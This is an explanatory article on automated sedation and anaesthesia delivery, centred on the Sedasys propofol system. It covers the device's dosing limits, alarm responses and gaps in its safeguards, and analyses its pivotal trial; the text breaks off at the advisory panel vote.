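# Automated anaesthesia delivery and the supervision of several machines by one physician

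## Sedation, anaesthesia and the people who give them

In automated anaesthesia delivery, a machine sets or adjusts the dose of a sedative or anaesthetic drug, usually based on the patient's vital signs or brain activity. The drugs range from those that keep a patient drowsy during a colonoscopy to those that keep a patient unconscious during major surgery. In the United States, one anaesthesiologist, a physician who specialises in anaesthesia, may supervise several operating rooms at once while other trained staff stay with the patients. With these machines, the same physician might also supervise procedures where nobody in the room has trained in anaesthesia. Whether that is safe depends on what can go wrong with a sedated patient, how fast it happens, and who would notice.

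### The continuum of sedation

Sedation deepens gradually, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists defines four levels of depth. The table gives its October 2024 definitions, as reprinted in Ipas' *Clinical Updates in Reproductive Health*, a handbook for clinicians.

| Level | Response | Airway | Breathing | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sedation | Normal response to speech | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
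| Moderate sedation | Purposeful response to speech or light touch | Needs no help | Adequate | Usually maintained |
| Deep sedation | Purposeful response only to repeated or painful stimulation | May need help | May be inadequate | Usually maintained |
| General anaesthesia | None, even to pain | Often needs help | Frequently inadequate | May be impaired |

Pulling a hand away from something painful is a reflex and does not count as a purposeful response. A patient who squirms may therefore look lightly sedated but be close to general anaesthesia.

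Every common sedative and opioid except ketamine can produce any depth of sedation, depending on the dose and the person, according to *Unscheduled Procedural Sedation Multidisciplinary Delphi Consensus Guidelines, Part 2* (Green, Roback and colleagues, 2026), a guideline that the American College of Emergency Physicians organised for urgent procedures. People differ in how strongly they react to the same dose, and one person needs different amounts at different moments. Green and colleagues report that most airway and breathing problems arise while the drug is taking effect or just after the painful part of the procedure ends. The later problems probably occur because pain counteracts the drug, so a dose that kept the patient comfortable becomes too much once the pain stops.

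Because nobody can predict exactly how deeply sedated a patient will become, the society says that anyone giving moderate sedation should be able to rescue a patient from deep sedation, and anyone giving deep sedation should be able to rescue a patient from general anaesthesia. Airway rescue may require only lifting the chin, but it may also require pushing air in through a mask or passing a breathing tube into the windpipe (intubation).

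### Propofol and its narrow margin

Propofol, an emulsion that clinicians inject into a vein, is both a sedative and a general anaesthetic. It works and wears off quickly, gives no pain relief, and can stop a patient's breathing.

The dose ranges of propofol for sedation and anaesthesia overlap once the drug is running continuously. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the brand Diprivan, revised in August 2022, most healthy adults under 65 need 2 to 2.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight to become unconscious. For sedation they need about 0.5, spread over three to five minutes. The usual rate for maintaining sedation is 25 to 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the rate that clinicians should generally reach while maintaining anaesthesia is 50 to 100, so a pump running at 60 could be doing either. The two ranges are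 not strictly comparable, because the anaesthetic range assumes a full induction dose beforehand and often nitrous oxide alongside.

Propofol takes about two minutes to reach its peak effect during sedation, and the FDA advises waiting three to five minutes between dose changes. A clinician who sees a restless patient and injects again after 30 seconds is adding to a dose that has not yet reached its full effect. Fast injection also raises the risk of low blood pressure and of apnoea, a halt in breathing, and opioids or other sedatives deepen these effects. *Diprivan PI*, an older version of the prescribing information, reports that after an anaesthetic dose of 2 to 2.5 milligrams per kilogram, 7 per cent of adults stopped breathing for less than 30 seconds, 24 per cent for 30 to 60 seconds, and 12 per cent for more than a minute. Ordinary sedation starts with a fraction of that dose, so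 these figures apply to a large overshoot, not to a typical colonoscopy.

No drug reverses propofol, so the clinician can only stop giving it and support the patient until it wears off. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2004, last amended 2019) therefore says that every patient given propofol should receive the care appropriate to deep sedation, even when the plan is moderate sedation.

The FDA goes further, reserving the drug for "persons trained in the administration of general anesthesia" who take no part in the procedure itself, whether the patient is sedated or under general anaesthesia. Even an endoscopist with full anaesthetic training would not qualify while performing the endoscopy. The rule is looser for intensive care patients who already have a breathing tube and a ventilator, for whom the FDA asks for skill in critical care, resuscitation and airway management. This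 difference suggests that the FDA's main concern is the patient's breathing.

A drug label does not bind US physicians as a law would, and practice departs from this one. The American Society of Anesthesiologists acknowledges that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, allows other qualified physicians to give or supervise deep sedation. Where no anaesthesiologist can take part, the society calls for a physician with airway skills to stay in the room throughout and another practitioner to do nothing but watch the patient. Green and colleagues reject all drug-based restrictions. They see no pharmacological basis for sorting sedatives into those "intended" for general anaesthesia and those not, and they note that nearly all modern procedural sedation is off-label.

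Direct evidence does not settle the dispute. The companion volume, *Unscheduled Procedural Sedation Multidisciplinary Delphi Consensus Guidelines, Part 1* (Green, Roback and colleagues, 2026), cites a systematic review that found no controlled trials comparing sedation outcomes across levels of professional competence. It relies instead on large observational series from many specialties, in which serious harm was extremely rare. Both sides have an interest in who is allowed to sedate. The guideline comes largely from specialties that sedate their own patients, and the anaesthesiologists' society is not among its endorsers.

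The patient's health also matters, and clinicians grade it by ASA physical status, a scale that runs from I (healthy) through II (mild disease) and III (severe disease) to IV (disease that constantly threatens life) and beyond. For maintaining sedation in patients of class III or IV, the FDA advises about 80 per cent of the usual propofol dose and forbids rapid injections. The scale is a weak predictor of complications. Green and colleagues analyse a study of some 139,000 sedated children in which the rate of major complications was 9.1 per 10,000 for those above class II and 4.6 per 10,000 for the rest. The risk was about twice as high in the sicker children, but a precaution that lowered it to the healthier children's rate would have to cover 2,227 of them to prevent one complication. Raters also often disagree about a patient's class. The absolute risks may differ in adults, such as middle-aged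 colonoscopy patients, so the finding is a stronger argument against selecting patients by the scale alone than against using it to adjust doses.

### Midazolam and an opioid

The older way to sedate a patient for endoscopy combines midazolam, a benzodiazepine that calms the patient and blunts memory, with an opioid such as fentanyl for pain. A nurse injects both on the endoscopist's orders and then monitors the patient. Popovici, Miutescu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* that this nurse may also do short, interruptible tasks during moderate sedation, but deep sedation calls for someone whose only job is to monitor the patient.

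Both drugs in this pair can be reversed, the opioid with naloxone and the midazolam with flumazenil. But Green and colleagues describe the combination's onset as slower and less predictable than propofol's, which makes it easy to give too little, or to give so much that it depresses breathing. Giving the two drugs close together also modestly raises the risk of adverse events.

In most of the comparisons that *Sedation for GI Endoscopy in the Morbidly Obese* reviews, patients were more satisfied when an anaesthesiologist gave propofol than when a nurse or the operator gave moderate sedation, formerly called conscious sedation. Endoscopists were also more satisfied, although total time in the room was longer. But John Saltzman, who worked on the 2018 guideline of the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE), told Healio (2018) that a benzodiazepine and an opioid still had a role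 in routine examinations of patients without special risk factors. The guideline recommends considering an anaesthesia professional for complex procedures, or for patients with several illnesses or a risky airway, according to the summary in Guideline Central's *Sedation and Anesthesia in GI Endoscopy*.

Sedation practice differs widely between countries. Audit data in *Trends and Variations in Colonoscopy Sedation* show that propofol use in the Netherlands has risen to only about 10 per cent of colonoscopies, with individual units ranging from none to 38 per cent. The choice of drug may shift again. In May 2026 ASGE (2026) released a draft update on remimazolam, a newer benzodiazepine, for comment.

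### What the monitors catch and miss

A pulse oximeter, which clips to the finger and measures oxygen saturation, is used universally but detects breathing problems late. The lungs and blood hold a reserve of oxygen, so a patient's breathing can stop well before the reading falls. Extra oxygen enlarges that reserve and delays the alarm further. Guidelines nonetheless call for extra oxygen in deep sedation, and it reduces episodes of desaturation. But in a study of 85,599 paediatric sedations that Green and colleagues cite, extra oxygen was not associated with how often staff had to intervene.

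Capnometry closes much of this gap. A thin tube at the nose samples exhaled carbon dioxide, and the signal disappears when breathing stops. Watching the chest is no substitute, because it can keep moving when the airway is blocked. Green and colleagues call capnometry the only monitor that promptly reveals failing ventilation in a patient receiving extra oxygen. Popovici and colleagues report a pooled analysis of nine randomised trials with 3,088 patients, in which capnometry cut the odds of low blood oxygen by 39 per cent and of severely low oxygen by 47 per cent, but did not significantly change apnoea or the need for assisted ventilation. These mixed results help explain why professional bodies disagree about it. The anaesthesiologists' society wants it for every patient on propofol unless the patient, procedure or equipment would make the reading invalid, while ASGE only suggests considering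 it when deep sedation is the target.

A blood pressure cuff typically takes a reading every five minutes, so it can miss a drop in pressure between readings. It gives no direct information about breathing.

Responsiveness is the oldest measure, and the four levels are based on it. The nurse speaks to the patient or taps a shoulder and grades the response on a scale. Each check can disturb the patient and interrupt the procedure. Green and colleagues also argue that responsiveness is the wrong measure of safety. In their view, a patient who breathes steadily is safe whether or not he answers, so staff should use responsiveness to judge comfort and capnometry to judge danger. The older view has some merit, because a patient who can still follow an instruction can breathe when told to.

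The bispectral index (BIS) estimates the depth of sedation without requiring the patient to respond. A sensor on the forehead picks up the brain's electrical activity, and a proprietary formula turns it into a number from 0 to 100. Popovici and colleagues match 70 to 90 with moderate sedation, 60 to 69 with deep sedation and 40 to 59 with general anaesthesia, but warn against treating these as fixed thresholds. Movement and electrical cutting tools distort the signal, and different drugs produce different patterns of brain activity at the same depth. BIS also does not measure breathing. Across 13 trials with 1,372 endoscopy patients, those with BIS monitoring had fewer episodes of low oxygen, but a statistical check on whether enough data had accumulated did not confirm the result.

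### Five degrees of automation

Any machine that doses these drugs uses some of those signals or none. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* describes the hallmark of automation as a machine's ability to change what it does, without direct input from the user, to reach a goal the user has set. Past and current equipment meets or falls short of this standard in different ways.

In manual dosing, a clinician decides every change in dose. Examples include a nurse injecting midazolam on an endoscopist's order and an anaesthesiologist setting a pump to a constant rate and later turning it down.

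In target-controlled infusion, the clinician chooses a drug concentration in the blood or brain, and the pump works out the rate using a model based on the patient's weight, height, age and sex. The pump first gives enough drug to bring the blood to the chosen level. It then replaces what the body clears and what seeps into muscle and fat, slowing down as those tissues fill. Regulators first approved such pumps, for propofol, in 1996, and clinicians now use the method on millions of patients a year, according to *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*. The pump doesn't measure the drug's effect, so only the clinician can notice if the patient differs from the model.

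Dose-advice software recommends a dose, and a clinician decides whether to give it. *Revolutionizing Patient Care*, a review of artificial intelligence in anaesthesia, describes programs that predict a dose from patient data, drug models and the body's responses during the operation.

Sedasys, a system that delivered propofol during endoscopy, could reduce or stop the infusion a clinician had ordered when its monitors detected a problem, but it could not exceed the ordered dose.

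In a closed-loop system, the clinician sets a target, such as a BIS of 50, and the machine repeatedly takes measurements and raises or lowers the dose to meet it. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* describes one such system, which uses BIS and the twitches of a stimulated muscle to dose a hypnotic, an opioid and a muscle relaxant during surgery.

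Risk does not rise steadily from one of these degrees to the next. A target-controlled pump can raise its infusion rate without monitoring the patient, whereas Sedasys monitored the patient and could only reduce the infusion. Feedback is also limited because it responds only to what has already happened. An experienced clinician deepens sedation shortly before a painful step, and *Robotic Anesthesia* lists Sedasys's inability to do this as one reason it was controversial.

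### Three roles for the physician

A physician can give the drug in person, as when an anaesthesiologist stays with one patient from start to finish. The person who notices a problem can then also fix it.

A physician can instead direct someone else who gives the sedation or anaesthesia. An endoscopist who directs a nurse is busy with the procedure, and the nurse may have limited airway skills. By contrast, an anaesthesiologist who directs nurse anaesthetists in several rooms has a colleague in each room who is trained to give general anaesthesia and to rescue the patient alone for some minutes. US law complicates these arrangements. *Anesthesia workforce under pressure*, from Becker's ASC Review, notes that nurse anaesthetists may practise independently in some states, while anaesthesiologist assistants work under state supervision laws.

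Alternatively, the physician can be on call nearby, giving no orders for this patient and coming only in an emergency. Safety then depends on someone in the room, or a machine, detecting the problem early, and on staff in the room keeping the patient oxygenated until help arrives. Regulators and professional societies describe such help as "immediately available", but the phrase does not by itself specify how many minutes the physician may take to arrive or how many patients they may cover.

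### Shortage and cost

The United States has more than 53,000 anaesthesiologists and more than 70,000 nurse anaesthetists, according to *15 numbers to know on the anesthesia workforce shortage*, a digest in Becker's ASC Review, a trade publication for surgery centres. The digest reports a projected shortfall of anaesthesiologists equal to 3,720 full-time posts in 2026 and 8,140 in 2031. *The anesthesia provider shortage*, by the staffing company Medicus Healthcare Solutions, attributes the 2026 figure to the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis, a federal body.

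Surgery centres also face financial pressure, as they increasingly pay anaesthesia groups a stipend, on top of what the groups bill for each case, to secure cover. Becker's ASC Review's *Why the anesthesia pipeline is failing*, citing the consultancy VMG Health, reports that the share of centres expecting to pay one rose from 28 per cent in 2024 to 44 per cent in 2025. A machine that let a centre use propofol without an anaesthesia professional at every bedside would therefore be appealing.

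The national shortfall is in non-metropolitan areas, which are expected to have 6,260 too few anaesthesiologists in 2026, while metropolitan areas are expected to have 2,540 more than they need. Machines that require an anaesthesiologist in the building would save money mainly where anaesthesiologists already work, and would do little for a rural hospital that has none.

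## How the Sedasys machine controlled propofol

Sedasys let a gastroenterologist and a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia sedate patients with propofol. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, developed it for colonoscopy and for upper endoscopy, in which the doctor passes a camera down the throat. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) explains how the device worked and the reasons for its approval. The FDA approved it only for minimal to moderate sedation of adults in ASA class I or II, and only where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available.

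### Two units and a handset

A bedside unit stayed with the patient from preparation to recovery. It contained the pulse oximeter, the blood pressure monitor, the electrocardiogram and a handset for testing whether the patient was responsive. In the procedure room, staff connected it by cable to a second unit, which held the infusion pump, the dosing software, the capnometer and a screen showing every reading. A backup battery let staff end the procedure if the power failed. One tube at the nose and mouth delivered oxygen and sampled the breath for carbon dioxide.

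Egan, a University of Utah physician who sat on Ethicon's scientific advisory board, explains in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* that this split suited busy endoscopy units because staff did not have to swap monitors as the patient moved between rooms. A drawback was that most of the sensors depended on one box. In March 2016 the FDA approved software changes to address bedside unit shutdowns caused by a wireless driver, according to *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*, a beudamed database entry that reproduces the agency's notice. It is unclear from the notice whether a shutdown ever happened during a procedure.

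The patient held the handset throughout. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017) report in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* that every three to five minutes the handset vibrated while a voice asked the patient to squeeze it. The machine timed the response and displayed the result. Squeezing on request is a purposeful response, which marks moderate sedation. Egan writes that the designers wanted to reliably detect when a patient no longer responds to "shout and shake".

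A missing squeeze is harder to interpret than a quick one, because a patient distracted by pain might also ignore the handset. The interval between prompts also matters because propofol peaks within about two minutes, so a patient could become deeply sedated and start to recover before the next prompt.

Some patients could not use the handset because of poor hearing, severe arthritis or an amputation. The machine instead prompted the nurse, who checked the patient and entered the result. The dosing limits in this "clinician response mode" were almost the same, except that the user had to confirm any increase of more than 25 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min). (The FDA's text has milligrams here, which must be a misprint.) Ethicon tried the mode on 20 of the 96 patients in its early studies. According to beudamed, the FDA approved a software change in February 2016 that let staff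 switch modes during treatment, so until then they apparently had to choose the mode before treatment began.

### From an entered rate to a dose

The endoscopist chose a maintenance rate and the nurse entered it. The software used that rate, the patient's weight and the guidance in propofol's label to calculate a loading dose, a larger first dose that brings the drug to its working level sooner. The pump delivered the loading dose over three minutes and then switched automatically to the maintenance rate.

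For an 80 kg patient, a rate of 50 µg/kg/min is 4 mg of propofol a minute. The emulsion contains 10 mg per millilitre, so the pump delivered 0.4 mL a minute.

Endoscopists could also order a single injection of the opioid fentanyl three minutes before the propofol started. Egan writes that the propofol doses were set for patients who had received fentanyl, because each drug strengthens the other. The pump delivered only propofol, so the clinician had to judge the combined effect.

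Sedasys capped the first maintenance rate at 75 µg/kg/min, the top of the label's usual range for sedation. After each increase, the software blocked another for three minutes so that staff could see its effect first. The patient's responses to the handset also limited how far the rate could rise.

Lin and colleagues describe two further limits: no single increase could exceed 50 µg/kg/min, and the rate could never exceed 200 µg/kg/min. That maximum was twice the top of the FDA's usual target range for maintaining general anaesthesia. Under these rules, staff could raise the 80 kg patient's rate from 50 to 200 µg/kg/min, or 16 mg a minute, in three steps, with as little as six minutes between the first and third. However, the handset should have blocked the later steps if the patient stopped squeezing. Doses were much lower in practice, and the average maintenance rate in Ethicon's early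 studies was 59 µg/kg/min.

A clinician could also press a button to give an extra dose for brief discomfort. This let staff deepen sedation just before a painful step, which the machine could not predict. Each extra dose was 0.25 mg/kg, which for the 80 kg patient is 20 mg, or 2 mL. The pump delivered it at 450 mL an hour, or 0.125 mL a second, so the patient received as much propofol in 16 seconds as in five minutes of the ordinary infusion.

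After an extra dose, the software blocked another for 90 seconds. That was long enough for staff to see the dose begin to work, since a propofol injection usually causes unconsciousness within 40 seconds, according to the FDA's label. But a dose takes longer than 90 seconds to reach its peak effect, so staff could give a second before the first had fully acted. If they pressed the button every 90 seconds, the extra doses alone would average about 167 µg/kg/min, more than double the cap on the first maintenance rate.

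### How the machine responded to its monitors

The pump would not deliver propofol unless oxygen was available, and the software raised the oxygen flow before it changed the propofol dose. Yellow alarms were early cautions and red alarms signalled possible danger. The table shows the thresholds and responses that the FDA lists, and adds Lin and colleagues' report that the machine also increased oxygen during apnoea.

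| Reading | Oxygen, litres a minute | Propofol infusion |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation 96% or above | 2, unless the clinician sets more (up to 8) | Runs at the rate ordered |
| Saturation below 96% | 8 | Runs at the rate ordered |
| Saturation 92% or below (yellow alarm) | 8 | Pauses, then resumes at a lower rate once the alarm clears |
| Saturation 88% or below | 12 | Remains paused |
| Saturation 85% or below (red alarm) | 12 | Stops until a clinician restarts it |
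| Apnoea (red alarm) | Increased | Stops until a clinician restarts it |
| Abnormal blood pressure or heart rate, fast breathing, high exhaled carbon dioxide (red alarm) | No change for this alarm | Runs at the rate ordered |

A low breathing rate could also trigger a yellow alarm. The extra oxygen that protected the patient also delayed any fall in saturation, so the machine depended more on the capnometer to detect slow breathing.

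The machine did not stop the drug when blood pressure was low, because the FDA did not consider low blood pressure closely related to over-sedation. The agency gives the example of a vasovagal reaction, a reflex in which the heart slows and blood pressure drops. Stretching of the bowel during a colonoscopy can trigger this reflex, and cutting the propofol may then be the wrong treatment. However, propofol also lowers blood pressure, so a physician had to work out the cause while the drug kept running.

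The same reasoning is less convincing for high exhaled carbon dioxide, since a patient who breathes too little retains the gas. One possible explanation is that oxygen flowing through the same tube dilutes the sample, which makes the measured level less reliable than the detection of a breath.

### A patient whose saturation falls

Suppose the 80 kg patient is receiving 4 mg of propofol and 2 litres of oxygen a minute, with an oxygen saturation of 97 per cent. If breathing becomes shallow and the saturation drops below 96 per cent, the machine raises the oxygen to 8 litres a minute but does not change the propofol rate.

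When the oximeter reads 91 per cent oxygen saturation, the yellow alarm sounds and the pump pauses. The reading is accurate to about 2 percentage points, or 3 if the patient moves, so the true figure may be 89 or 93. The nurse should check the patient at once, and may need to lift the chin or tell the patient to take a breath. A two-minute pause withholds only 8 mg of propofol, and the drug already in the body continues to act. If the patient had an extra dose a minute earlier, its effect is still growing.

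If the saturation recovers and the alarm clears, the pump restarts by itself at a lower rate. The FDA's summary gives no figure for the reduction.

In this case the saturation keeps falling. At 88 per cent the oxygen rises to 12 litres a minute, and at 84 per cent the red alarm sounds. The pump has already paused at the yellow alarm, but after the red alarm the infusion can no longer resume by itself. Someone has to treat the patient, perhaps by opening the airway or pushing air in through a mask, and then decide whether to restart the drug. The machine could not give either treatment, and more oxygen at the nose does little for a patient whose airway has closed.

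Had the patient stopped breathing altogether, the apnoea alarm should have stopped the pump earlier, while the saturation was still close to normal.

### Why Sedasys was not a closed-loop system

Lin and colleagues stress that Sedasys was not a closed-loop system, because it could never raise the infusion rate by itself. It also had no target to maintain. It was not a target-controlled infusion system, because the clinician chose an infusion rate rather than a propofol concentration. Egan notes, however, that its loading doses and brief pauses imitated target-controlled infusion.

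The FDA called the device "semi-autonomous" and described its control as negative feedback, meaning that signs of too much sedation made it give less propofol. The automatic restart after a yellow alarm was a partial exception, since the pump resumed the infusion without an order, though at a lower rate than the clinician had set.

Reviews often miss this distinction. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* calls Sedasys a closed-loop system, and *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* groups it with machines that adjust the dose to maintain a target depth of anaesthesia.

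The difference matters when a sensor is wrong. In a closed loop, a false signal that the patient is too lightly sedated can cause the pump to give more drug. In Sedasys, a loose finger clip that produced a falsely low saturation reading could only interrupt the propofol, leaving the patient uncomfortable. Such readings were evidently a practical concern, because the February 2016 software changes also altered how the machine handled them. A falsely normal reading was more dangerous because the infusion would continue, though at a rate a clinician had chosen.

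With this design, the endoscopist and the nurse made every decision to give more propofol. They had to notice when a patient was uncomfortable, judge how much more drug was safe, and raise the rate or press the button for an extra dose.

### The gap in the safeguards on extra doses

The machine restricted extra doses given by button much less than it restricted the infusion. According to the FDA's account of the main trial, only the 90-second lockout could prevent an extra dose, even when the patient had low oxygen or apnoea or did not respond to the handset. The FDA's description of the device adds that the machine displayed a caution if a clinician requested an extra dose during a yellow alarm, and a warning during a red alarm for apnoea or low oxygen, but the clinician could still give the dose.

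For the 80 kg patient, the pump could therefore stop an infusion of 4 mg a minute because of low oxygen and then deliver 20 mg in 16 seconds when someone pressed the button. That dose is more than the 8 mg withheld during a two-minute pause.

Clinicians routinely gave extra doses, with at least one in 267 of the trial's 347 colonoscopies, or 77 per cent. On average, extra doses supplied 27.8 mg of the 104.7 mg of propofol that a patient received, or 27 per cent. If that average includes patients who had no extra doses, those who had them received an average of about 36 mg, a little under two doses for someone weighing 80 kg.

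These figures show that staff often used the less protected route, but not whether they used it on patients who were already in trouble. The figures do not show how many extra doses clinicians gave during an alarm, and the FDA does not link the trial's episodes of unintended deep sedation to the button.

Letting a clinician override the machine can be useful, because an oximeter can give a false reading and a patient who ignores the handset may be in pain and need more sedation. An override is hard to justify when the capnometer and the oximeter both indicate that the patient has stopped breathing. Ethicon designed the device for staff without anaesthetic training, and a warning on a screen protects a patient only if those staff understand it and act on it.

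Lin and colleagues describe the rule differently, writing that poor breathing, low oxygen, apnoea or a lack of response would block extra doses as well as increases in the infusion rate. Their account deserves some weight because their hospital in Seattle used Sedasys for 2,677 colonoscopies in the year from September 2014. Five members of the group had also been consultants to the company. Egan gives a third version, in which the machine delivered propofol only by infusion, with no separate injections. The FDA and Lin and colleagues both contradict him, though he may have been describing only the basic infusion plan.

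The machine that hospitals used may have differed from the one in the trial. According to beudamed, the FDA approved modifications to the hardware, firmware and software on 16 June 2014, more than a year after the original approval and less than three months before the Seattle hospital began using Sedasys. The notice does not list the changes, which could have included a new block on extra doses.

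Later updates cannot explain the conflict. The beudamed entry for October 2015 mentions fixes for three unspecified faults, but it came after the year that Lin and colleagues studied. The notices from February and March 2016 list other changes and do not mention extra doses.

The FDA's account is the better evidence for the trial and the device as first approved, because the agency examined this feature specifically and described it in two places. It remains uncertain whether the software on the machines in use from September 2014 blocked an extra dose when a patient had stopped breathing or only displayed a warning.

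## The trial and approval of Sedasys

Ethicon's main evidence that an endoscopist and a nurse could use Sedasys safely was a single randomised trial run from March to October 2007. Patients on Sedasys had less trouble with low blood oxygen than patients on midazolam and an opioid, but more of them went into deeper sedation than intended. Ethicon and the FDA disagreed for years about how much the deep sedation mattered, and the FDA did not approve the machine until May 2013.

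### How the trial worked

Ethicon first tried Sedasys on 96 patients in the United States and Belgium, with an anaesthesiologist present at every procedure. An anaesthesiologist operated the machine for half of the patients, and an endoscopist and a nurse operated it for the other half. The FDA reports no significant difference in low oxygen between the two groups, though with 48 patients in each, only a large difference would have been detectable. The FDA accepted the results as enough to justify a larger trial with no anaesthesiologist present. One patient did not respond for two minutes to a trapezius squeeze, a painful pinch of the muscle between the neck and shoulder.

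The main trial enrolled 1,000 adults at eight centres, 721 having a colonoscopy and 279 an upper endoscopy. Ethicon randomly assigned 496 to Sedasys and 504 to their centre's usual combination of midazolam and an opioid. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. Each centre chose the doses for its usual sedation, but every patient in that group had to receive at least 2 litres of oxygen a minute, the default flow on Sedasys.

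The trial was unblinded, and NEJM Clinician notes that industry funded it. Knowing the treatment can affect how satisfied physicians feel and which events staff choose to report, though it is very unlikely to affect oximeter readings.

The patients were fairly healthy. The trial excluded anyone with a body mass index of 35 or more, diagnosed sleep apnoea or a resting oxygen saturation below 90 per cent, and anyone whose procedure was likely to last more than 45 minutes. Patients in ASA class III could enrol, but only 28 did. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the patients whose airways are most likely to close under sedation.

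### Oxygen levels

The primary endpoint, the measure that would decide whether the trial succeeded, was the area under the curve of oxygen desaturation. It combines the number, length and depth of episodes in which saturation stays below 90 per cent for more than 15 seconds. The definition implies that depth is measured down from 90 per cent, so a patient who spends 40 seconds at 85 per cent scores 5 points times 40 seconds, or 200 second-per cent. A patient with no qualifying episode scores zero. The trial aimed to show a lower average with Sedasys than with usual sedation.

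| | Colonoscopy: Sedasys | Colonoscopy: usual sedation | Upper endoscopy: Sedasys | Upper endoscopy: usual sedation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Mean desaturation area (second-per cent) | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients who desaturated | 18 (5%) | 56 (15%) | 17 (12%) | 24 (17%) |
| Lowest saturation in any patient | 72% | 39% | 53% | 68% |
| Patients with apnoea over 30 seconds | 127 (35%) | 119 (33%) | 52 (38%) | 57 (40%) |
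| Mean recovery time (minutes) | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Physician satisfaction (out of 100) | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |
| Patient satisfaction (out of 100) | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 87.9 |

Sedasys met the goal for colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not for upper endoscopy (p = 0.315). If the two methods worked equally well for upper endoscopy, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one in almost a third of trials.

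A small number of patients account for these averages, because about 95 per cent of the Sedasys colonoscopy patients scored zero. One patient on usual sedation scored 7,040, about a fifth of that group's total. The FDA therefore reran the analysis without the extreme values. They had not created the difference, because without them the colonoscopy result became stronger (p = 0.001) and the upper endoscopy result came close to significance (p = 0.053).

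Two of the eight centres, with 126 and 18 colonoscopy patients, had far more desaturation than the rest in both groups. They treated about a fifth of the colonoscopy patients on usual sedation, but those patients accounted for 82 per cent of that group's total desaturation area. At the other six centres, desaturation area averaged 1.8 for Sedasys and 22.5 for usual sedation, based on the FDA's figures. Without the two centres, Sedasys still had a statistically significant advantage, and its relative advantage was larger, but the absolute gap shrank from 81 to about 21.

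Heavy doses of midazolam are one possible explanation. In the usual-sedation group, 71 of 354 colonoscopy patients received 3 or 4 mg, although the drug's label advises no more than 2.5 mg as a single dose. But Sedasys still succeeded when the FDA excluded those patients. Midazolam also cannot explain why Sedasys patients at the larger of the two centres averaged 84.9, when the only other centre above 2.9 was the very small one. Something about the patients, the staff or the monitoring there must have affected both groups.

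Patients in both groups stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds about equally often, which makes it harder to argue that Sedasys made breathing safer. Its advantage lay in keeping patients' oxygen levels up during these pauses. It did this by stopping a short-acting drug and turning up the oxygen, whereas patients on usual sedation had no automatic increase in oxygen. The trial cannot separate the two effects. If the extra oxygen accounted for most of the benefit, a simple device that turned up the flow might have achieved much of the same benefit with the older drugs.

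Patients on Sedasys recovered about three and a half minutes sooner, which matters to a unit with a full schedule. Faster recovery is expected with propofol, whether a person or a machine gives it. Physicians much preferred Sedasys, though they knew which method they were using. Patients were only slightly more satisfied with it, and the FDA did not consider the difference significant for either procedure.

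The lack of blinding seems to have affected the adverse event reports. The monitors recorded desaturation in 80 patients on usual sedation and 35 on Sedasys, but staff reported it as an adverse event 28 times in the usual-sedation group and once in the Sedasys group. Some of the episodes under usual sedation were longer and deeper, but the difference in reports is so much larger than the difference in readings that staff probably judged similar episodes differently. For the same reason, the total adverse event counts, 48 with usual sedation and 34 with Sedasys, deserve less weight than the oximeter data.

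### Deeper sedation than intended

The trial graded sedation on Ethicon's adapted version of a six-point scale. A score of 5 meant minimal sedation, 4 to 2 moderate sedation, 1 deep sedation and 0 general anaesthesia. Patients in both groups were typically lightly sedated, with average scores between 4.2 and 4.5.

Twelve of the 496 patients on Sedasys (2.4 per cent) and five of the 504 on usual sedation (1.0 per cent) were sedated more deeply than intended at least once. The difference is 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.2 points lower on Sedasys to 3.0 points higher. The trial is therefore compatible with no difference, and also with one extra case of unintended deep sedation for every 33 patients on Sedasys.

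Five of the Sedasys patients and one patient on usual sedation reached general anaesthesia. If each of the six cases were equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least this uneven would happen 22 per cent of the time.

Neither comparison proves that Sedasys caused more deep sedation, but an increase is plausible because propofol has a narrow margin between moderate and deep sedation. The burden of proof was also on Ethicon, which had to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device was safe.

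Most deep sedation was brief. It averaged 0.1 minutes per colonoscopy patient in both groups, including patients who had none. But one Sedasys patient was deeply sedated for 16 minutes, and one patient on usual sedation for 22. The FDA described the Sedasys episodes as "non-sustained", which is hard to reconcile with 16 minutes unless that total was made up of several short episodes.

### No serious events in 496 patients

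The FDA counted no serious adverse events among patients on Sedasys, and none of them died, was hospitalised or had a perforated bowel. The group under usual sedation had one serious adverse event, a partial bowel obstruction that neither the drugs nor the equipment caused. One patient in that group needed mask ventilation.

A clean record in 496 patients is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate of serious events is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 496 times. With a rate of 1 in 165, that chance is still about 5 per cent. By the usual standard, then, the trial could not rule out a serious event in every 165 patients. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of patients.)

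The true rate of serious harm was probably far lower, but the trial could not measure it. If Sedasys seriously harmed 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of this size would still record no such harm 95 times out of 100. Johnson & Johnson's press release on the approval, *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013), estimates that 15 million people in the United States were candidates for the procedures. At 1 in 10,000, 1,500 of them would be seriously harmed. The trial could not measure the rate of serious harm in the usual-sedation group either, so it could not show which method caused less.

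### The advisory panel

Ethicon applied for approval on 25 March 2008, and the FDA agreed to an expedited review. On 28 May 2009 a panel of outside advisers on anaesthesia devices voted 8 to 2 to recommend approval with conditions.

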